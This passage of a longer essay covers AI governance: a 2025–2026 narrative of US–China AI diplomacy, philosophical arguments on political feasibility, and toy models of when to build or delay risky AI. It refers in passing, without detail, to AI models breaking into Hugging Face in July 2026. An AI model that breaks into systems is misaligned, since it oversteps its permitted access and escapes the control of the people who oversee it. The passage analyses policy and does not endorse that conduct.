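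By then, a second shock had pushed in the opposite direction from the first. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Share prices fell sharply, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American companies to compete harder. Leicht considers it a fairly marginal technical event that the media reaction turned into a major one.

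The retreat was only partial. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 that summer to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. The Act's rules were harder to remove than Biden's order because changing them required new legislation.

These years are also evidence against Leicht's suspicion that only the first wake-up call matters much. ChatGPT drew politicians towards regulation in 2023, DeepSeek strengthened those who wanted to race in 2025, and attention swung back to safety in 2026. Politicians' positions seem to have been less fixed than he feared.

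### From the export controls of June to the resignations

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House judged that binding international coordination on AI was close to impossible. A few months later, the US government acted quickly on its own. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare later described the result as a de facto licensing system, although an executive order of the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

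This happened before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot explain it. It also did not mean that the administration wanted to slow AI down. Later in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still saying that the biggest AI risk to the United States was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A government that wants to win an AI race may also want to control who gets its best models.

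The mood changed after July. By the end of August, 1,370 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement warning that development might accelerate until no one could control the results. They wanted the US government to lead in creating global guardrails. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI by early October, too late to influence the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

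Borelli's article shows that the concern was spreading to people who usually oppose regulation. He rejected any attempt to stop American companies from building AI responsibly, but he wanted Trump to discuss the pace of development with Xi, as Reagan had negotiated with the Soviet Union. He thought slowing American progress would be futile unless China slowed too.

### What the United States and China agreed

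Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both governments' official statements. The countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House called these the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text used "AI" throughout. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the dialogue is not limited to the far more capable systems that researchers mean by the term.

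The two texts also differed slightly on timing. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". Like the 1963 hotline, the channel requires little of either side. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither side explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

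The governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but some experts it consulted valued the new working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

On 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech in New York. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

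Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the same week. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government seems to have published an official text, so the exact terms are uncertain. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

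Bessent described two different rules. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Either rule would be hard to verify, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or a program gave an order.

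In November 2024, Biden and Xi had already affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their official accounts of the meeting. The new understanding covers many more weapons, but so far the only source for it is one minister's description.

It is unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. It was still due on 17 November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The leaders evidently discussed military AI there, but a conversation between presidents is different from a working session where specialists compare methods for testing models.

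### Whether shocks or diplomacy brought the agreements about

The diplomacy had started before the break-in. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that trip announced that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn. On 24 July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was ready to carry out the "important consensus" on AI that the two leaders had reached, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). They had last met in May, so they presumably reached the consensus then.

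Officials also had a forum ready. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade talks, shortly before the Washington summit. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI. It was the first within those trade talks, but American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. This process had a good chance of eventually producing the incident channel.

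Other evidence suggests that the shocks mattered. On 14 September, Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the summit agenda to concerns about catastrophic risk. Two days later, Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. In June, he had stressed the danger of falling behind. His position may have changed less than it seems, because he was still describing the two countries as competitors in November. Still, one would expect governments to want a channel for reporting incidents after a serious one.

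The summit would almost certainly have taken place without the break-in, and the leaders would probably have said something about AI. The shocks plausibly moved the subject up the agenda and made an incident channel more attractive. This resembles the ozone and test-ban cases, in which a shock sped up or strengthened something officials were already working on. The September agreement came about two months after the break-in, a shorter interval than any in the table of earlier shocks. But the agreement is not binding, and it calls for even less from the two countries than the Chernobyl conventions required of their members.

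### What did not change

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI development, and their dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The leaders' agreement does not require any company in either country to stop training a model, and neither government has accepted foreign inspectors. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said at the summit that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

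By September, the United States and China were cooperating on AI safety to some extent, but they have not so far accepted limits on development. This does not refute the judgment that Chatham House published in March, which concerned binding coordination. The obstacles that Wilkinson and colleagues identified in Washington and Beijing remain. At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida, scheduled for mid-December.

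## Whether past surprises show that cooperation is feasible now

People who hope for an AI treaty often answer the objection that it is infeasible by saying that many great reforms looked just as unlikely before they happened. Southwood and Wiens (2016), in *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”*, call this the Appeal to History and argue that it is unsound.

### The Appeal to History

The argument is common in philosophy and politics. Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who wants to overhaul world trade, points to Manchester, where 11,000 people signed a petition against slavery in 1787. If they could "recognize and stop their country's crime", he writes, so can the citizens of a depressed American steel town today. Lawford-Smith imagines someone asking, in the days of slavery, whether emancipation was feasible. She thinks we know it was, because it happened. She then asks the same question about nuclear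 disarmament, deep cuts in greenhouse gases and the abolition of factory farming, and says we can only make "more or less educated guesses" about these. In 2013, the British foreign secretary, William Hague, used the end of the slave trade and a new treaty on arms sales to argue that governments could end sexual violence in war.

Southwood and Wiens reconstruct the argument in five steps:

1. Some things that seemed obviously infeasible in the past, such as ending the slave trade, actually happened.
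2. If something actually happened, it was feasible in the circumstances beforehand.
3. So ending the slave trade was feasible beforehand.
4. If changes as great as that were feasible then, it may well be feasible now to overhaul unfair trade practices or drastically cut carbon emissions.
5. So these changes may well be feasible now.

In the AI version of the argument, the first step could cite the 1963 test ban or the Montreal Protocol, and the fourth would concern an AI treaty. Southwood and Wiens attack the second step, which another philosopher, Juha Räikkä, had treated as trivially true. The fourth may look like the weakest, since one treaty is little evidence about another with different parties and stakes.

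### Why a fluke does not count

On 24 March 1944, a German fighter set a British bomber on fire after a raid on Berlin. The fire ruined the parachute of the rear gunner, Nicholas Alkemade, and he jumped without it. He fell about 18,000 feet into pine trees and snow, and survived with a sprained leg. It would be odd to say that surviving was feasible for him when he jumped. Southwood and Wiens conclude that an outcome is feasible only if achieving it would not be a fluke. Since some things that happen are flukes, an outcome can occur without having been feasible, and the second step is false.

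They define a fluke as an outcome that is "modally fragile", meaning that it occurs in too small a proportion of the possible situations that fit a given description of the circumstances. Many slightly different situations fit the description of a man jumping from a burning bomber at 18,000 feet without a parachute, and he dies in nearly all of them. Alkemade's survival was therefore a fluke, even if the laws of physics made it certain given the exact wind and position of every branch.

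One could avoid the objection by defining feasibility so weakly that flukes count. Lawford-Smith's binary test comes close, since an outcome passes if any available action has a chance of producing it. A mining company days from bankruptcy could then feasibly save itself by buying a lottery ticket. Southwood and Wiens reply that someone who makes the Appeal to History cannot use such a weak definition. Hardly anyone in the eighteenth century thought that ending slavery would break a law of nature, so it would never have seemed infeasible in this sense. Almost every political proposal would pass the test, including a Marxist utopia in Australia, and nobody would need history to defend the feasibility of any of them.

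The abolition of slavery may well have been feasible rather than a fluke, but the evidence for this has to come from the conditions at the time and the way the campaign succeeded.

Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends the account that Lawford-Smith developed with Gilabert, but makes a concession about luck. On Silva's reading, feasibility concerns intentional action, which often takes skill as well as opportunity. An amateur who somehow completed a successful heart operation would not show that amateurs can feasibly perform one. In a note that cites Southwood and Wiens, Silva adds that it would be difficult to tell whether a one-off success of this kind was feasible or a fluke. This is a gap in Southwood and Wiens's argument, because they never say how rarely an outcome must come about in the relevant cases to count as a fluke. A treaty that would have come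 about in 15 per cent of those cases could count as either feasible or a fluke. Carey (2025) notes in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* that Southwood still held in 2022 that "feasible" implies "not fluky".

### A treaty that depended on a crisis

Whether the test ban was a fluke depends on how we describe the situation before it, and Southwood and Wiens would leave that description to historians. In early September 1962, the public knew that the talks were deadlocked and had no reason to expect a nuclear crisis in October. But Khrushchev had decided that spring to put missiles in Cuba, and American spy planes were likely to find them. A historian would therefore describe some kind of confrontation as probable. The crisis was a surprise but not a fluke, because whether an event is a fluke depends on how easily things could have gone differently, not on what people knew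 at the time.

The crisis ended peacefully in good part because of luck, and a nuclear war would have prevented the test ban. To the extent that the treaty needed both the crisis and a lucky escape from it, it is poor evidence that Kennedy and Khrushchev could have reached the same agreement by trying harder that September. The ozone hole depended less on luck. Once there was enough chlorine over Antarctica, the ozone was going to collapse every spring, and if the British team had missed it, someone else would probably have found it.

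Whether an outcome is a fluke also depends on how specifically it is described. Southwood and Wiens imagine a professor whose students include the brilliant Brunhilde and the abysmal Anton. It would be a fluke if Anton got a job in a top department, but not if one of the professor's students did, because Brunhilde usually would. It may have been a fluke that three governments signed that particular treaty in August 1963. Some limit on nuclear testing by 1970 depended much less on chance, since public fear of fallout, worry about China and an existing draft all favoured it. For someone deciding whether to build risky AI, the relevant chance is that some shock leads to some useful agreement within ten years. That could be much higher than the chance that a particular accident leads to a particular treaty, which is tiny.

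### Counting the failures

A referee for Southwood and Wiens's paper suggested a version of the Appeal to History that omits the second step. Over the centuries, people have achieved many moral goals that seemed infeasible. If we have no better evidence about a new goal, the long-run frequency of such successes suggests that its chance of success is high enough to justify spending resources on it.

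Southwood and Wiens accept that this version avoids their objection about flukes, but they argue that a frequency has to include the failures, and nobody knows how to count them. It is unclear whether each failed attempt to abolish slavery should count separately, or whether to include goals that people once considered moral and now find repugnant, such as keeping women subordinate. Many failed attempts have also left no record. Southwood and Wiens see no principled way to settle these questions and conclude that the argument "seems doomed to unintelligibility".

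This is too pessimistic for narrower questions. Southwood and Wiens are discussing the whole set of moral goals in history that people thought infeasible. Researchers studying Swiss floods could count failures because they decided in advance which floods to include. Someone could likewise list every formal arms control negotiation since 1945, find out what informed observers expected at the time, and count how many of those they thought hopeless succeeded. The answer would be imprecise but meaningful.

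Southwood and Wiens instead recommend working out what caused a past success and which conditions those causes needed, doing the same for the proposed change, and comparing the two. The test ban, for example, needed no inspectors. A ban on training more capable AI probably would need them, since a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. The test ban is therefore better evidence for modest agreements on AI, such as the incident channel, than for a ban on training.

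### Likely to happen and achievable by trying

The philosopher David Estlund points out that you could easily dance like a chicken in front of your boss, but you almost certainly never will. Similarly, governments may be well able to agree to an AI treaty but have no intention of doing so. Carey thinks philosophers are mistaken to look for a single meaning of "feasible" that covers both what people can do and what they are likely to do, because people judge feasibility for several purposes.

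One purpose of feasibility judgments is to decide which proposals deserve any discussion. Southwood considers this their only purpose. A second is to assign blame, where it matters whether people would have succeeded if they had tried, and ordinary unwillingness is no excuse. A third is prediction, which needs the actual probability of success, including the probability that anyone will try. People can also use feasibility judgments to compare a proposal with something similar that has worked elsewhere. Carey imagines campaigners against the death penalty who know that voters will respond to its cost but not to appeals to human dignity. The campaigners would be irresponsible to ignore this when they plan, although they can still blame the voters for not responding to those appeals.

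The table gives two invented cases in which a treaty is equally likely, but for opposite reasons. The assumption in both is that a treaty is impossible unless governments seriously try for one.

| | Chance that governments try | Chance of success if they try | Chance of a treaty | Chance of a treaty if governments become 10 points more likely to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing governments, hard problem | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
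| Unwilling governments, easier problem | 10% | 90% | 9% | 18% |

Someone who cannot influence governments should treat the two cases alike. But it is fair to blame governments for the lack of a treaty only in the second case, which is also the only one where persuading them would make much difference.

The necessity claim relies mainly on prediction. The 62.5 per cent threshold in the pandemic example applies to the probability that governments will adopt the defence programme. A programme that they adopt by a fluke protects people as well as a planned one, so the flukiness objection does not affect this part of the argument. Southwood and Wiens say that they are discussing only the yes-or-no sense of "feasible". If past surprises show that forecasters tend to put such chances too low, a decision-maker should raise the estimate even if every one of those surprises was a fluke. But this reasoning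 also helps defenders of the necessity claim, because they have to show only that governments probably won't cooperate, not that they can't.

Achievability by trying matters when the person making the claim could help bring about the alternative. Lawford-Smith lets agents cite other people's unwillingness as an obstacle, but not their own. In her example, Australia can treat Kim Jong-un's refusal to let North Koreans leave as a fact about the world, but Kim cannot. Similarly, an AI company should estimate the chance of a treaty assuming that the company does what it reasonably can to support one. If it leaves out its own possible efforts, it is partly predicting its own behaviour and using that prediction as an excuse.

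Exceptions arise because people sometimes have good reason to distrust themselves. Gilabert describes Celeste, a talented party leader who fears that more time in power would corrupt her. She could stay honest, but he thinks ignoring the risk would be irresponsible. A government might likewise expect its successors to cut a pandemic programme's budget. It can include that risk in its estimate, but it should also consider how to make the programme harder to cut.

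### Duties to make cooperation more feasible

Gilabert's dynamic duties are duties to make a good outcome achievable later. They depend on what he calls dynamic power, the ability to affect now what one can do later. His historical example is the labour movement, in which workers first campaigned for the vote and then used it to win shorter hours, minimum pay and safer workplaces.

A dynamic duty can also require an agent to give up power, and Gilabert suggests eliminating nuclear arsenals as a possible example. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be opening its data centres to inspectors before any law requires it, which would show governments and other companies that inspections can work. Developers could also design ways to verify limits on training, or promise publicly to stop if their rivals do. They are better placed than most to do these things because they know how the systems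 work and have the attention of governments.

Silva suggests that another way to weaken opposition is to pass "sunrise" laws, which take effect only many years later, when today's opponents have less to lose. Governments could agree now on limits that begin when AI reaches a defined level of ability. But the delay would do little to reduce opposition from companies that expect to reach that level within a year or two.

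A first step with a smaller immediate benefit can be the better choice if it could lead to something more valuable. Suppose governments can choose between a voluntary safety code, worth 6 units, and a small joint project to test inspection methods, worth 4. Only the joint project could lead to a treaty with inspections, worth 20 in total. If p is the chance that it does, the project's expected value is 4 + 16p, which is higher than 6 when p is above 12.5 per cent, even though someone who considered only what is feasible today would choose the code.

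Suppose a developer's lobbying lowers the chance of the pandemic defence programme from 70 per cent to 40. Before the lobbying, the case for AI failed because the chance was above the threshold of 62.5 per cent. The case now succeeds, and the developer may be right that the chance is only 40 per cent. Southwood thinks such cases show that blame does not depend on feasibility, since we criticise people for not doing what was infeasible at the time if they had made it infeasible themselves. Carey replies that we blame them because they could feasibly have acted properly at some earlier point. On both views, the developer is at fault.

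It is less clear whether the fault makes it wrong to build the AI. If the damage is permanent and the danger of a pandemic is real, refusing to build would punish the developer but also harm everyone the AI might protect. But soft constraints are seldom permanent. If the developer could bring the chance back up to 65 per cent by publicly changing sides, its estimate should be 65 per cent, and the case for AI fails again. Lawford-Smith makes a related point: people who are too unreliable to include in a joint project have no duty to take part, but they may be blameworthy and have secondary duties. A developer that helped to block cooperation might owe the public an honest account of what it did and support for the next attempt. The developer also profits if cooperation is no longer possible, which is a good reason to let someone else judge whether it is.

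### The danger of wishful thinking

An attempt can be justified even if it will very probably fail. Alkemade had no duty to survive, but Southwood and Wiens think he arguably had a duty to his family to try, since staying in the plane meant almost certain death. In Gilabert's example, a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck. You should draw a card, although the chance is only 1 in 52. In both cases, trying and failing is hardly worse than not trying. The same is true of campaigning for an AI treaty, which takes little effort compared with what is at stake. But holding back a useful AI because a treaty might come leaves people exposed to other dangers in the meantime. So a 2 per cent chance of a treaty could justify working for one and still be far too low to rely on.

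People who want a treaty also have a motive to remember the surprises that went their way. Governments can surprise in the other direction, as the United States did when it left the WHO after helping to start a revision of the health regulations. Defenders of risky AI can make their own Appeal to History, arguing that engineers have often done things experts considered impossible and so may make superhuman AI safe. Anyone who raises their estimate of the chance of a treaty because of past political surprises should be prepared to lower their estimate of the risk from AI because of past technical ones, unless there is a reason to treat the two differently.

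Another problem is that feasibility can change slowly. Silva uses same-sex marriage in the United States to show that feasibility really changes. Support rose from 12.6 per cent of Americans in 1988 to 54.9 per cent in 2014, partly because younger generations had replaced older ones, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide the following year. This is good evidence against treating a low estimate of feasibility as permanent, but the change took more than a quarter of a century. Silva also warns against assuming that a goal is feasible just because nobody can assess whether it is, since the same reasoning would let us assume that we are all brains in vats.

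Carey warns that excessive pessimism can also do harm by steering people towards worse outcomes, which may then make better ones harder to reach. Gilabert calls excessive optimism about feasibility "naive idealism" and excessive pessimism "conservative realism". He treats ignorance about what is feasible as itself a soft constraint, which people may have a duty to reduce. A company that calls an AI treaty hopeless should therefore be able to say which governments have refused which terms, and whether anyone has offered them better ones.

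## How a possible shift changes the decision to build or wait

A government or company that decides not to build risky AI this year can decide again next year, after politics has had time to change. The pandemic example left this out and treated the decision as a one-time choice. A simple model can show how likely a change must be for waiting to be safer. All its inputs are invented, so it illustrates how the quantities trade off but does not estimate real risks.

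### The basic model

Building the AI now causes a catastrophe with probability p and otherwise ends the background danger. While people wait, a background catastrophe strikes at a yearly rate h, and the political alternative arrives at a yearly rate λ. Once the alternative has arrived, the total remaining risk, including that of a pandemic that gets past the new defences, is q, which is smaller than p.

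In a year of waiting, there is a chance h of a catastrophe, which raises the risk from p to certainty, a loss of 1 − p. There is also a chance λ that the alternative arrives, which lowers the risk by p − q. Waiting is safer if λ(p − q) is greater than h(1 − p), which gives the threshold

λ > h(1 − p)/(p − q).

If p is 10 per cent and q is 2 per cent, the alternative must be more than 11.25 times as likely as the background catastrophe to arrive in any given year.

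| Risk of building now (p) | Background risk per year (h) | λ must exceed | Equivalent chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 2.25% a year | 20% |
| 10% | 1% | 11.25% a year | 68% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 6.3% a year | 47% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.9% a year | 9% |

In the first row, waiting is safer even if the treaty will probably not arrive within ten years. In the second row, waiting is safer only if a treaty is more likely than not.

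As long as the rates are constant, the threshold doesn't depend on how long people are prepared to wait before giving up and building. Someone who waits until either the alternative or the catastrophe arrives faces a total risk of W = (h + λq)/(h + λ). Someone who waits at most T years and then builds faces a weighted average of W and p, with a weight of e^(−(h+λ)T) on p. That average is below p exactly when W is, so T affects only how much there is to gain by waiting. With h at 0.2 per cent a year and λ at 2.5 per cent a year, the risk is 9.3 per cent for waiting indefinitely, 9.8 per cent for waiting up to ten years, and 10 per cent for building now.

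The rates may not be constant, and nobody knows λ. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 5 per cent or zero. The average is 2.5 per cent, just above the 2.25 per cent needed to favour waiting in the first row of the table. But each year without a treaty makes it more likely that the true rate is zero, and after four years the average has fallen below 2.25 per cent. The best plan is then to wait four years and build if there is still no treaty.

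The thresholds also help show when it matters how far to discount an estimate of political feasibility. In the earlier example, a decision-maker gave equal weight to estimates of 10 and 30 per cent for a treaty within ten years, to get 20 per cent. That is almost exactly the threshold in the first row, so a slightly different weighting would change the decision. If h is 1 per cent, even the 30 per cent estimate is too low to meet the threshold, so there is little point in arguing about the weights.

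### Rivals who may build first

Suppose that rivals finish a risky AI of their own at a yearly rate r, and that theirs causes a catastrophe with probability p'. The threshold becomes

λ > [h(1 − p) + r(p' − p)]/(p − q).

With h at 0.2 per cent, r at 20 per cent and p' at 15 per cent, λ must exceed 14.75 per cent a year. That rate would give a 77 per cent chance within ten years if nothing else intervened. But the rival would often finish first, so at this threshold the political alternative would come first only about 42 per cent of the time.

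The rival's effect on the threshold depends on how much more dangerous its AI would be. If the rival's risk is 12 per cent instead of 15, the threshold halves to 7.25 per cent. If both AIs carry the same risk, r drops out of the formula and the threshold returns to 2.25 per cent. A company therefore cannot justify building just by saying that somebody else will. It has to show that its own AI would be safer, and companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate the difference.

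A government might also fear losing power to a rival, which the formula leaves out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes this fear in a model where a player who waits will either lose strategic independence to a rival whose AI works or die in the same disaster as everyone else. In this model, making the disaster worse does not stop a race that has begun, because waiting does not protect a player from it. The paper contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

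Both r and λ depend on what rivals can see of each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that would each stop at some level of danger if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point. If each learns of it slowly enough, it is also possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain.

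Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be the type that would never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster, and if it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever. Better monitoring can make things worse for a while, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

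A modest political step could therefore help before any treaty exists. If governments could observe each other's largest training runs and this halved r to 10 per cent, the threshold in the example would fall from 14.75 to 8.5 per cent.

### When the shock is the catastrophe

If the political alternative depends on a shock, λ is the yearly rate of shocks multiplied by the share of shocks that lead to cooperation. If the yearly chance of a shock is 10 per cent and 25 per cent of shocks lead to cooperation, λ is 2.5 per cent, which is just enough to favour waiting when h is 0.2 per cent. But the historical record is compatible with a share between 10 and 40 per cent, which would put λ between 1 and 4 per cent.

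Some shocks may also be too large to survive. If 1 per cent of shocks are the catastrophe itself, they add 0.1 percentage points to h. The threshold then rises from 2.25 to 3.375 per cent, and waiting becomes more dangerous than building, with a total risk of 12.5 per cent compared with 10 per cent. In this example, building becomes the safer choice if only about one shock in 450 is fatal.

People who expect an accident to bring governments together should therefore estimate how often such an accident would be fatal. Demonstrations and reports of near misses are better than accidents because they can raise λ without raising h. Shocks that push governments to build faster are harmful because they raise r.

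### The value of keeping a choice open

Environmental economists have studied similar decisions, such as whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore. The OECD uses the term *quasi-option value* for what a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment until they have learned more. It credits the idea to separate work by Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how this idea relates to a similar result about business investment.

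Suppose it will be clear in five years whether a treaty is achievable, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it is. The background risk over those five years is 1 per cent. If people never build the AI and never get the treaty, the background risk over the following century is another 18 per cent.

| Policy | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Build now | 10% |
| Promise never to build | 16% |
| Wait five years, then build only if there is no treaty | 9.3% |

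The third policy is better than building now because it leaves the option to build later, and nobody can undo a catastrophe. Someone who compared only the first two policies would build now.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption fits politics fairly well, because a change of government or an improvement in relations between rivals can happen without anyone building a more dangerous AI. It fits AI safety less well, because researchers learn much of what they know by building and studying new systems.

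*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model, in which a regulator wants to control a firm that may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. Going slowly preserves the option of stopping later. But they also think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because further development taught people a great deal and more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. That version of their paper dates from June 2026, a month before AI models broke into Hugging Face.

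Waiting is not fully reversible either. A company that stops may lose its lead and its best researchers, and a society that waits may suffer a pandemic it could have prevented. Quasi-option value is a reason to give waiting some extra weight, but it does not show that waiting is always better.

### If the AI becomes safer in the meantime

So far p has stayed at 10 per cent however long people wait. Safety research could lower it. If p falls by a proportion g each year, waiting is better as long as

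λ(p − q) + gp > h(1 − p).

Without a political alternative, λ is zero and the condition becomes gp > h(1 − p). Binder published a simple model of this trade-off in 2021, and Bostrom summarises it in the paper discussed below. In that model, people should launch a superintelligent system when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch falls to the level of the background risk.

With h at 0.2 per cent and p at 10 per cent, waiting is better than building now if the AI's risk falls each year by more than about 1.8 per cent of its current level, for instance from 10 per cent to 9.8. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting remains better for about 16 years, until p is just under 2 per cent, even if politics never changes. The necessity claim then fails regardless of treaties, because a safer version of the same AI is itself a less risky alternative.

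The answer also depends on what the decision-maker counts as a catastrophe. A government that counts its own defeat in war has a higher h than humanity as a whole. If its h is 1 per cent, it would launch once p fell to about 9 per cent. Making AI somewhat safer could therefore lead such a government to launch while the risk is still far too high for everyone else.

Nobody knows how fast safety research lowers the risk. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model of a leading AI company around this uncertainty. In the model, a month's delay is worthwhile if the research done in that month lowers the risk from all later development by more than the risk of running the existing AI for another month. The model's numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assume a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over eighteen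 months of development at full speed. If the company pauses for a year at the start and moves its research computing power into safety work, the risk falls to 15 per cent. A pause that begins after about month 17 increases the risk, because the existing AI is already dangerous and little development remains for new safety knowledge to protect.

If safety research achieves nothing, a pause only adds danger in Gan's model. In his scenario, a company can pause for only about a year before a rival catches up. With λ at 2.5 per cent, the chance that a political alternative arrives within that year is about 2.5 per cent. Most of the benefit of such a short pause would have to come from safety work, so a company that said it was waiting for governments to act but did no safety work would achieve very little.

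### Ordinary deaths as a cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for arguing that preventing human extinction should be a global priority. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks when people alive today should want superintelligence for their own sake. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent AI could cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

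In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. He gets the second figure by holding everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch then increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

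Bostrom then allows for safety research while people wait. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a range of assumptions, including these:

| Yearly fall in the AI's risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
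| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very fast, a short delay is enough to make the system safe, and if it hardly falls, people gain little by waiting.

Bostrom's model differs from Binder's mainly in the harm it attributes to delay. It counts every death, which comes to 2.5 per cent a year, whereas Binder's counts only events that end humanity's prospects, which might happen at a rate of 0.1 or 0.2 per cent a year. If the AI's risk is 10 per cent, Bostrom's formula favours a delay only when safety research cuts that risk by at least about 20 per cent of its current level each year. For the same AI risk and a background extinction risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the required cut in Binder's model is 1.8 per cent.

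Adding a political alternative to Bostrom's formula has an even larger effect. With p at 10 per cent, q at 2 per cent and no safety progress, waiting is better only if λ exceeds 27 per cent a year, which means a 93 per cent chance of a shift within ten years. This assumes that the alternative is a safer route to the same superintelligence, perhaps through an agreement to test it jointly before launch. A pandemic defence programme or a permanent ban would not stop people from ageing, so neither would count as an alternative. Bostrom has in effect changed the first premise of the necessity claim by making old age the grave harm that AI must avert.

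Delay also looks better at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and get its help. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In one version of the model, researchers do not know how dangerous the system is and test its safety repeatedly. The best policy there is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A sensible policy on political alternatives could work the same way, with a longer wait if negotiations progress and a shorter one if they collapse.

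In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the paper as reckless. He objects that it ignores everyone not yet born, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make people care about them. He also thinks it misjudges the living. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. Many care about the future of humanity for its own sake, and the calculation gives this no weight.

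Bostrom says that he is examining only one moral perspective and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He put off the analysis that counts future generations, and he adds in the online version that it may never get done. Häggström considers this an evasion, because policymakers may act on the half that Bostrom chose to publish.

In the model, much of their disagreement is about h. If only people now alive matter, h should include their ordinary deaths, and waiting for politics to shift does great harm. If humanity's survival matters most, ordinary deaths hardly affect h, because new generations replace the old, and the threshold is back near 2 per cent a year. Most people probably care about both, but even a modest concern for future generations can outweigh the harm from delay, since extinction would prevent so many lives.

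### Agreements that collapse

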